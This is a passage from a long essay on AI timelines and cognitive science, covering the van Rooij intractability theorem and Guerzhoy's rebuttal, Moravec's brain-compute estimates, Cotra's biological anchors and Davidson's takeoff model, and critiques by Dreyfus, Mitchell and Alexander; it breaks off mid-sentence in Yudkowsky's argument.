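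The proof works by contradiction. It uses a result from the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara, who proved in 2022 that a problem van Rooij and colleagues call Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. In this problem, someone receives strings of *n* bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.

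Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance by giving her the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. They would run her method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. If a perfect program exists, her method must eventually produce one that beats chance. If no program can beat chance, hers can't either. The best program's score would therefore reveal the answer quickly. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so Ingenia has no fast learning method.

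Van Rooij and colleagues draw broad conclusions from this. Real engineers have limited time and worse data, so they face a harder version of the problem and must be failing at it, however impressive their products look. Their systems must be wrong "in exponentially many situations", and rigorous tests will reveal the errors. Van Rooij and colleagues say the same of systems that model only one open-ended ability, such as language or reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers who could quickly model each piece and quickly put the pieces together would have a fast method for the whole.

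### What the theorem leaves out

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, accepts that the mathematics proves something but denies that the result is about human behaviour. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he argues that the mistake lies in the distribution *D*. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof Ingenia's method has to work on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore requires a method that can learn from practically any distribution.

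This matters a lot because human behaviour is highly structured. People who play chess mostly follow the rules, and people who write English mostly produce recognizable words. A learning method might exploit this structure and still fail completely on meaningless strings. The theorem shows that no fast method learns everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is among the things no fast method can learn.

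Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the proof depends on the data coming from humans, so the same steps would "prove" that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks have done well since 2012. The steps would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that *D* is not completely arbitrary, because the proof covers only distributions from which a fast process can draw samples. Van Rooij has treated this restriction as significant. Human behaviour presumably meets the condition, since brains produce it in real time, but so does much that no person would ever do, such as emitting the output of a cryptographic code designed to be unpredictable. Defenders can also reply that people can carry out any algorithm, including hard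 ones, so human behaviour does contain the difficult cases. Guerzhoy doubts this too, because people have little working memory and need pen and paper for long calculations. If the training data include their written steps, the learning problem may become much easier.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If no feasible process could do that, either humanity's existence was an exponentially unlikely accident or the widespread belief about hard problems on which the theorem depends is false. The argument is suggestive but not decisive, because engineers might not have the billions of years or the planet that evolution had to work with.

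The theorem's low standard is also a problem for it, because language models predict the next word of unfamiliar human writing far better than random guessing would. This isn't a formal refutation, since writing is only one part of human behaviour and intractability concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complicated. But intractability alone doesn't show how much computation is needed at any particular size, including the size of situations that people actually face, so the theorem cannot support a forecast about the next few decades.

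Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning will produce human-level AI, and he agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. His objection has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. When van Rooij and Guest returned to the subject in 2026, they cited the theorem as established and didn't address his objection.

If the theorem fails, the argument that engineers cannot build a mind fails too. The case against makeism also includes the claim that building a mind would not explain how it works. That claim doesn't depend on the theorem, and it becomes more important if engineers do build such machines.

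### Behaving alike and working alike

Guest had already defended that other claim with the neuroscientist Andrea Martin. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), they examined how researchers use neural networks to draw conclusions about brains. They found a pattern in which researchers show that a network's outputs or internal activity correlate with data from people, and then suggest that the network does what people do.

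As a strict deduction, this inference commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If a model works as the brain does, its behaviour should match the brain's, but it doesn't follow that a model whose behaviour matches works as the brain does. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks with identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Nobody could learn how the clockwork runs by opening the digital clock.

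They also accuse researchers of applying the rule only when networks succeed. Engineers can alter a photograph of a panda so slightly that no human notices, and a network will classify it as a gibbon. If matching behaviour showed that networks see as people do, this failure should show that they don't. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs a different design or better training.

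The logical point is correct, but it rules out only certainty, not evidence. Scientists in every field infer causes from effects by looking for effects that rival causes would not produce. The two clocks look the same on a mantelpiece, but up a mountain a pendulum clock will run slightly slow, while a digital one won't. Sorting methods can be told apart in a similar way, because when the list doubles in length, some take four times as long and others only a little more than twice as long. A model that made the same odd mistakes as people, took longer on the same problems and broke down under the same conditions would be a much better candidate than one that merely got the same answers. Guest and Martin accept that such data can support a theory, but they insist that somebody has to propose the mechanism first, and that a high correlation is no substitute for doing so.

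Similarly, if Sutton's project produced an agent that learned as well as a squirrel, this would not show that squirrels learn by the same principles.

### Tide tables

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists, many of whom now use language models in their research, that AI systems are neither minds nor theories of minds.

They compare such systems to tide tables. Sailors could predict the tides long before anyone could explain them by the moon's gravity, and people still use tables to look up high water. Nobody thinks the tables explain the tides. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, Guest complains that people make this mistake about AI models. A preprint of the article describes a large language model as a compressed table that fills in missing entries by interpolating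 between the ones it has.

Unlike a tide table, a theory of gravity lets us work out how the tides would change if the moon were farther away. If it were twice as far away, its pull on the tides would be about an eighth as strong.

Van Rooij and Guest add that psychologists' tasks are not the same as the abilities they want to explain. A psychologist may study memory by asking people to recall lists of words. A model that recalls as many words as people do may still explain nothing about how people remember a face or the way home.

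The tide table is a less convincing analogy for language models. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible sequences of twenty words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. No network could store an entry for more than a tiny fraction of them. To do well on new sentences, it has to pick up regularities, and theories are made of regularities. Van Rooij and Guest could reply that regularities buried in billions of numbers explain nothing. That is true for now, but people might still learn from the network, just as they could learn from a tide table by noticing that high water follows the moon.

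### Building as an experiment

Some researchers accept that a machine is not a theory but still think that people can learn about minds by treating the building of a machine as an experiment. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a post by infinitefaculty, a researcher who works between the two fields, lists the scale and richness of learning experience among the main lessons.

In *Language and Thought: The View from LLMs* (2025), Daniel Rothschild, a philosopher at University College London, uses AI to test a speculation by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that a mind with language may be so unlike a mind without it that we shouldn't call both of them minds. It would be unethical to raise a child without language to find out, but engineers have in effect run a version of the experiment by training some systems on language and others on images or games. Rothschild argues that the systems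 trained on language are the ones that can draw inferences across a wide range of subjects. He thinks this is because words are abstract and compact, which makes reasoning computationally manageable.

Rothschild's argument avoids the fallacy that Guest and Martin describe, because his main conclusion is about what some system can achieve by learning from language. Showing that something is possible takes only one example, whatever mechanism the example uses. His conclusion about why it works is less secure. Text records a great deal of reasoning that people have already done, as well as encoding facts efficiently, and a network might benefit more from those worked examples than from the abstractness of words. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training networks on text with the arguments removed. The application to humans is weaker still, and Rothschild treats it as a further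 question.

Gary Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas ran a more direct test of language models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Pattern Matching* (2026). They replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense, much as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky", and asked models what the passages meant. The models often recovered the original meaning from the grammar and the few ordinary words left.

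No table of past sentences contains these passages, so the result counts against the simplest form of the claim that the models work like lookup tables. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence rather than a poor imitation of it. They have shown that the structure of a text carries more of its meaning than most people would have guessed, which is a discovery about language as well as machines. Which patterns the models use is still unknown from this work, and a critic could fairly say that "pattern matching" names the ability without explaining it.

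### Building from a theory

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, takes a middle position. He wants to build machines that think as people do, but from explicit theories of thought. He and his colleagues write programs that represent the world in terms of objects, causes and people's goals, and that use probability to calculate which explanation best fits the data.

The clearest example is a program for learning handwritten characters, which Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) described in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. The program represents each character as a sequence of pen strokes made of simpler parts that recur across alphabets. Given a new character, it searches for the most probable way of drawing it. After a single example, it picked out the same character from a set of twenty with an error rate of 3.3%, compared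 with 4.5% for people. It could also draw new versions of the character that human judges could barely tell from versions drawn by people.

By Guest and Martin's reasoning, this success doesn't prove that people recognize characters by imagining pen strokes. But the researchers stated the mechanism before running the program, so they could test its parts. When they removed the assumption that characters are made of reusable parts, the program made many more errors. They could explain why the program worked, which the makers of an ordinary neural network generally can't do.

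Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij are suspicious even of projects like this. In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), they argue that researchers who try to reverse engineer the mind end up violating their own principles. One of those principles is that many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but a programmer who starts from a theory has still tried only one. Tenenbaum's approach is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because his programs make detailed predictions about human judgments that psychologists can test against those of rival theories.

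Sutton would object for a different reason. His bitter lesson implies that a general learning method with enough computation should overtake any program with built-in concepts of strokes, objects and other people's goals. He may be right about performance, since Tenenbaum's programs cover a far narrower range of tasks than a large language model. But when one of these programs does something that people do, its makers have a possible explanation of how people do it, which they can test. A learning system that outperformed the program would not by itself provide a better explanation.

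## The case that computing power sets the date

Sutton's second claim requires two numbers: how much computation a machine needs to match a mind, and how fast computation is getting cheaper. The date can be calculated from these without anyone understanding how a mind works. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known early calculation of this kind. Later forecasters have kept his basic method but changed what they count.

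### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and engineers had already written vision programs for robots that do a similar job. By Moravec's account, the retina looks for edges and movement at about a million points in the image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions, the elementary steps of a computer program, for each point. Matching the retina therefore takes

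1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 1 billion instructions per second

The retina's processing is equivalent to 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS), the unit engineers used at the time to rate computers. The human brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so scaling by volume gives the whole brain 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

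Moravec's figure is the computing power an efficient program would need to do the brain's work. Simulating the brain would take more. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec calculated that his figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. That is probably too few to imitate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He assumed programmers could replace groups of about a thousand neurons with something simpler that has the same effect, as they had done for the retina.

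To get a date, Moravec also needed a price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 already did a few million MIPS, but he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Human-like machines would make economic sense once their computers cost about $1,000. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he put a 1997 personal computer at just over 100 MIPS. It had to become a million times faster, which takes 20 doublings. In general,

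year = 1997 + *d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B* / 100)

where *B* is the brain's worth in MIPS, *d* is the doubling time in years, and the logarithm counts the doublings. Moravec had seen doubling times of two years up to about 1980, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. The three rates give 2037, 2027 and 2017. He expected the hardware in the 2020s.

The argument's main strength is that the date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power. A thousandfold error in that estimate adds or removes only ten doublings, which at 18 months each moves the date by 15 years. Someone who thinks Moravec badly underestimated the brain can multiply his figure by a thousand and still get a date within the lifetime of people alive in 1998.

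| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 MIPS (a thousandth of Moravec's) | 2007 | 2012 | 2017 |
| 100 million MIPS (Moravec's) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 100 billion MIPS (a thousand times Moravec's) | 2027 | 2042 | 2057 |

The argument is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the estimate of the brain's computing power. Changing the doubling time from 12 months to 24 delays Moravec's date by 20 years. With an 18-month doubling time, the brain estimate would have to be ten thousand times too low to cause the same delay. If the doublings stop before computers reach the brain estimate, the formula gives no date.

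Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is rough. He scaled up from the retina by volume, which assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing as the same volume of retina. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, only a thousand times as many. Scaling by neurons instead would have cut his estimate to a hundredth and brought the date forward by ten years.

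Moravec checked his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, then, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measurement of that fraction. If it were one part in 3,000, the same match would imply that the brain is a hundred times more powerful than he estimated.

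Moravec expected the hardware for human-level AI in the 2020s, but machines that could do everything humans can nearer 2050. He compared human abilities to a landscape that the growing power of computers was flooding. The water had already covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He placed social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the highest peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century.

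### Why AI stalled

If computing power sets the pace, AI should have advanced enormously between 1960 and 1990, when computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful. Most people thought it hadn't. Moravec answered that AI researchers never got the extra power.

A typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS for thirty years, which Moravec rates as barely the power of an insect, because researchers moved to cheaper machines about as fast as computing got cheaper. In the mid-1960s, when the United States was spending heavily on defence research after the Soviet Sputnik launch, AI laboratories had access to $10 million computers. Funding fell in the 1970s and they used $1 million machines, then bought $100,000 minicomputers by the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations by the end of the decade. By 1990, 1 MIPS cost only $1,000 and there was no reason to buy anything less powerful. The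 power available to each program then doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

He also pointed to computer chess, which kept improving while most of AI stalled. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and in forty years the programs went from dreadful to world champion. In robot vision, he saw abilities grow with computing power. At 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a patch of grey in a complicated scene, and at 100 MIPS a road.

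This is good evidence that a lack of computing power held AI back, but weaker evidence that computing power was the only thing missing. Moravec credits progress in chess to a handful of good ideas as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore. He also says that chess attracted talented programmers. Chess has exact rules, so a faster program can play better just by looking further ahead, whereas nobody in 1975 knew how to use extra speed to make a program better at conversation.

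McCarthy took the opposite view, saying that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. The Stanford laboratory he ran had a machine of about 1 MIPS for most of that decade. If he meant machines like that one, he and Moravec disagreed by a factor of about 100 million about how much computing power a mind needs.

### What the brain estimates count

Other people have estimated the brain's computing power from its wiring. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

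In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used Moravec's 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second as his lower estimate. For his higher estimate, he counted the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. He assumed 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse and five bits per signal, which gave roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. The higher estimate assumes that a machine has to reproduce these signals, while Moravec's assumes that a program can skip most of them.

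The most thorough estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain is Joseph Carlsmith's, in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods. First, he estimated what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Second, he used Moravec's method of scaling up from parts of the brain whose work computers can already do. Third, he calculated an upper limit from the brain's energy use and the minimum energy physically required to erase information. Fourth, he looked at how much information moves within the brain. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed.

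Carlsmith's central figure is lower than Kurzweil's largely because he thinks synapses carry signals less often. He estimates that a typical synapse carries between 0.1 and 2 signals a second, while Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second and Bostrom 100 signals a second.

FLOP, instructions and synaptic signals are different units, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Bostrom's higher figure is a thousand times Moravec's, which would put the date 15 years later if computing power doubles every 18 months. Carlsmith's 10<sup>21</sup> is ten million times Moravec's figure and would put the date about 35 years later than Moravec's does. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, a forecast is robust to the disagreements among these writers, but not to every number that Carlsmith thought possible.

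### From running a mind to training one

By 2020 the fastest supercomputers performed more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second, a hundred times Carlsmith's central estimate, and none of them ran anything like a human mind. The obvious explanation was that nobody had the right program. Forecasters who think in terms of computing power needed a way to account for the effort of finding it.

In machine learning, developers produce a program by training a network, which takes far more computation than running the finished network for an hour or a day. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years. A machine that thinks as fast as a person but needs that much practice takes an enormous amount of computation to produce, even if it takes little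 to run afterwards.

Moravec had anticipated part of this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and then copy the results into each robot. But his date depended only on the price of the robot's own computer.

Counting training makes the amount of computing needed much larger, but it also justifies a much larger budget. Moravec set his threshold at $1,000 because each artificial worker would need its own computer. Developers pay for training once and can then run as many copies as they have computers for, so it can make sense to spend billions of dollars on it.

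### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the most influential forecast of this kind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she estimated how much computation developers would need to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020, and when they could afford it. She defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, making the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. This threshold differs from human-level AI, though she thought a single model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to have such an effect.

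For most of her estimates she used the formula

training compute = *F* × *H* × *KP<sup>α</sup>*

*F* is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. *KP<sup>α</sup>* is the number of separate trials the model needs to learn from. Cotra fitted this expression to theory and past results, with *K* around 1,700 and *α* around 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the trials.

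*H*, the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes about a second if the task is to predict the next word, but might take an hour if the task is to become good at learning unfamiliar video games.

For the video-game case, Cotra supposed that a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size would be enough, with 3 billion parameters and 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP per subjective second. One trial of 3,600 seconds then takes 3.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP. By the formula, training takes about 65 billion trials, or about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in total. That would have cost around $200 million at 2020 prices, which she thought was enough to explain why nobody had done it.

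A transformative model would be far larger, and nobody knew how large. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which she called "anchors", and gave each a probability.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute (FLOP) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's speed, with trials of about 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> | 20% |
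| Genome | The brain's speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The brain's speed, with trials of about 9 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's speed, with trials of about a year | 10<sup>38</sup> | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

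The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs while growing up, as if that were a training run. A brain that performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because babies may be born with knowledge that a network has to learn, and partly because existing networks needed far more data than people do. She still thought the result was too low. AlphaStar had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $1 million to train, so if a little more were enough to transform the economy, some company would probably have done it already. She therefore ruled out, or gave less probability to, amounts of computation that companies could easily afford, which raised this anchor's median from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

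At the other extreme, the evolution anchor is based on the assumption that developers can do no better than natural selection. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system she put at 10,000 FLOP per second. With 10<sup>21</sup> of them alive at any time over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total comes to 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She thought this would very likely be more than enough. On the same assumptions, training AlphaStar to play StarCraft, a game no worm can play, took less computation than all animal brains together perform in one second.

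The genome anchor rests on the fact that evolution searched through genomes, which hold only about 750 megabytes, rather than all possible brains. If developers could find an equally compact description of a mind, they would need far fewer trials. Cotra doubted that they could do so soon. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If genome size determined the number of trials, a network that learned new games quickly should have cost only a few million dollars, but researchers had tried to build such networks without success.

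The other three anchors account for 65% of the probability and differ only in the horizon. All three assume a model that performs about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per subjective second, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain. They also assume it has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Moving from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the training compute by ten million.

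Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought it could be long because people learn new skills much more efficiently than neural networks, and natural selection probably shaped this ability over generations that lasted months or years. Training a network to learn that well might therefore require trials of similar length. But developers might not need such long trials. People can judge a step towards a distant goal without waiting for the outcome, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework. Developers can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain many of them together. And some skills carry over from short problems to long ones. For example, a model that has learned the general method for addition can add numbers of any length. Cotra gave the most weight to a horizon of medium length.

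### How the anchors give a date

To turn these amounts into years, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarizes. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen about a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. If we take 2.5 years for algorithmic progress, the yearly growth factors multiply to

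1.32 (price) × 1.41 (spending) × 1.32 (algorithms) ≈ 2.5

The product is the growth of effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computation.

A simplified calculation shows roughly how Cotra got her date. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which at 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor requires 75 million times as much. If the computing power of a training run grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, reaching that level takes about 20 years, which gives 2045. Her full model, which limits growth and spreads probability over all the anchors, had a median of 2052. She gave her own median as 2050, rounded to avoid suggesting too much precision.

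She also put an 18% chance on transformative AI by 2036 and 80% by 2100, according to the table of her results in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*. Her forecast varied widely across the assumptions she considered reasonable. Her conservative version had a median of 2090 and a 2% chance by 2036, while her aggressive version gave 45% by 2036.

The forecast was influential among people who worry about advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, called it the most informative forecast he knew, with some caveats, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he said the method had influenced his views about dates more than anything except his trust in other people's judgment.

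Epoch AI points out that Cotra's date works best as a soft upper limit. She asked when developers could afford to train one enormous model by brute force, and they might find a cheaper method first. Her argument is therefore more cautious than Moravec's, which assumed that somebody would write efficient software by the time the hardware was cheap. Cotra's larger anchors allow for very inefficient software and assume that developers wait until they can afford to train it. Neither argument works if no amount of training with known methods would be enough, so Cotra reserved 10% of her probability for that case.

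### Davidson's revision

In Cotra's model, AI has no effect on its own development until transformative AI arrives. Her colleague Tom Davidson thought this was unrealistic. A system that can do a fifth of people's work would attract investment and help researchers design better chips and training methods, so the final stage of development should go faster.

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy builds effective compute from the same three trends as Cotra's model. It adds the "effective FLOP gap", which is how many times more effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks than to readily do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value. His best guess was 10,000. As AI crosses the gap, it takes over more of the research that improves chips and software, and investors put more money into both.

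Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expected the crossing to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says the feedback also moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

### What went wrong

Alexander wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible and that even 2043 seemed rather late. Cotra had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022. Alexander asked how a model whose assumptions had mostly held up could have produced a date that now looked twenty years too late.

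In a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to check the forecasts against AI's actual growth. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to multiply by about 3.6 each year, but it multiplied by about 10.7. They were close on spending and the price of computation, though they hadn't accounted for developers continuing to lengthen their training runs. Their biggest error was in algorithmic progress. They had expected methods to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 3, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

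Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the other three main parts of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computation researchers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen by a factor of 44, or by half every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers can optimize directly for a standard image test but not for a goal that nobody has reached.

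A halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7 times a year. If she had used that figure unchanged, she would have been closer, but still well short of 3. Most of the error therefore came from the evidence, and the rest from her adjustment. Alexander's explanation for the low figure is that researchers had already found most of the savings in matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task, but still had plenty to find in the most advanced models. The rate of 3 is also uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 times a year for catching up with existing models.

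To see how far this moves the date, take Alexander's figure of about twelve orders of magnitude between the models of 2020 and Cotra's target. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the crossing takes

years = 12 / log<sub>10</sub>(*g*)

This is about 22 years if *g* is 3.6 and about 12 if it is 10.7, so counting from 2020, the date is 2042 or 2032. The anchors matter less. If Cotra's target was too high or too low by a factor of ten, the date moves by under two years with the lower *g* and by about one year with the higher. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except the middle one barely changes her result.

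*Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 post that reruns Davidson's model with Epoch AI's figures, gives an even wider gap between expected growth, at 2.5 times a year, and actual growth, at about 12 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, from 2020 to 2050, the year Cotra chose. The two accounts may differ over the forecast because Cotra expected growth to be rapid until 2025 and slower afterwards.

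Davidson's original model had AI capable of automating the whole economy in around 2040. The post's new growth rates alone move that date to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from lowering the estimate of how much effective compute full automation needs, from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. This reflects a judgment that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, so full automation should be less far away than Davidson had assumed. Together, the two changes give late 2028. Allowing for slower growth and a range of other assumptions brings the post's average to 2030.

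The growth figures are measurements, although algorithmic progress is difficult to measure. The 2.5% is closer to a guess. According to the post, it is hard to ground in data, and a figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the date substantially. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. That overstates the effect, at least for Davidson's model, where better growth figures accounted for only about half the change.

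Alexander also dismisses the short-horizon anchor too quickly. He rules it out because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, but Cotra's horizon is the length of a trial in training, not of the tasks the finished model can do. She listed the possibility that short training would produce longer skills as a reason to take the anchor seriously. The anchor's median is 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP. GPT-3 used about 10<sup>23</sup>, and six years of growth at 10.7 times a year brings this to about 10<sup>29</sup>, so when Alexander wrote, AI had not yet reached the amount of computing at which the anchor could fail.

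Cotra's forecast shares the main strength of Moravec's argument, and her choice of anchors has done little harm. Like his argument, it is also sensitive to the growth rate. Moravec had to project the price of computers, for which he had nearly a century of records. Cotra and Davidson also had to project how fast researchers would improve their methods, and they had only a few years of data on image recognition. By Alexander's figures, better methods accounted for almost half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so even a forecast that starts from computing power needs an estimate of how quickly researchers will have new ideas.

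## The case that new ideas set the date

Cotra and Davidson treated new ideas as one of several trends that bring advanced AI closer. Other writers think new ideas determine whether those trends lead to human-level AI at all. On their view, nobody can use computing power to predict the date without knowing how to build such a machine.

### First steps

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticized AI from the 1960s onwards, objected to the belief that any improvement in a program counts as progress towards human intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing can never get the monkey there, even though each branch brings it closer, and a chart of its height wouldn't show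 where the tree ends.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell applied this to more recent systems. People had greeted the chess machine Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. Mitchell thinks people misjudge such steps because they don't notice how much their own minds do when they follow a conversation or walk down a crowded pavement. Neural networks also often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations that give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. A network can therefore beat people on a test of reading comprehension and still be a poor reader. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell expected common sense to be the main obstacle.

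She listed self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had turned out much harder than people expected. Five years later, driverless taxis work in several cities and millions of people talk to chatbots every day, though housekeeping robots are still far from common. The chatbots grew out of GPT-3, so GPT-3 was a step toward one of the technologies she listed. Early success still can't prove that a method will lead to human-level AI, but Dreyfus's objection is weaker against a method that has succeeded at many different tasks than against one that has only won at chess.

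Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) illustrated a similar worry about Cotra's method with a Victorian scientist predicting when people will build spaceships. The moon travels through space, so the scientist uses its size as his anchor for how big a spaceship must be. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long, and he reckons that ships double in length every 18 years. He thinks the moon is 350 kilometres across (it is really ten times that), which is nearly 11 doublings away, so he expects spaceships in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to match the median of Cotra's model. Ships really are getting longer, but the scientist needs a rocket to reach space, not a longer ship.

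### The 20-watt argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the research institute MIRI, argued that no biological quantity can fix the date. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, wrote the argument as an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. He says the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about making minds, and how much computing power they would need given that knowledge. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when

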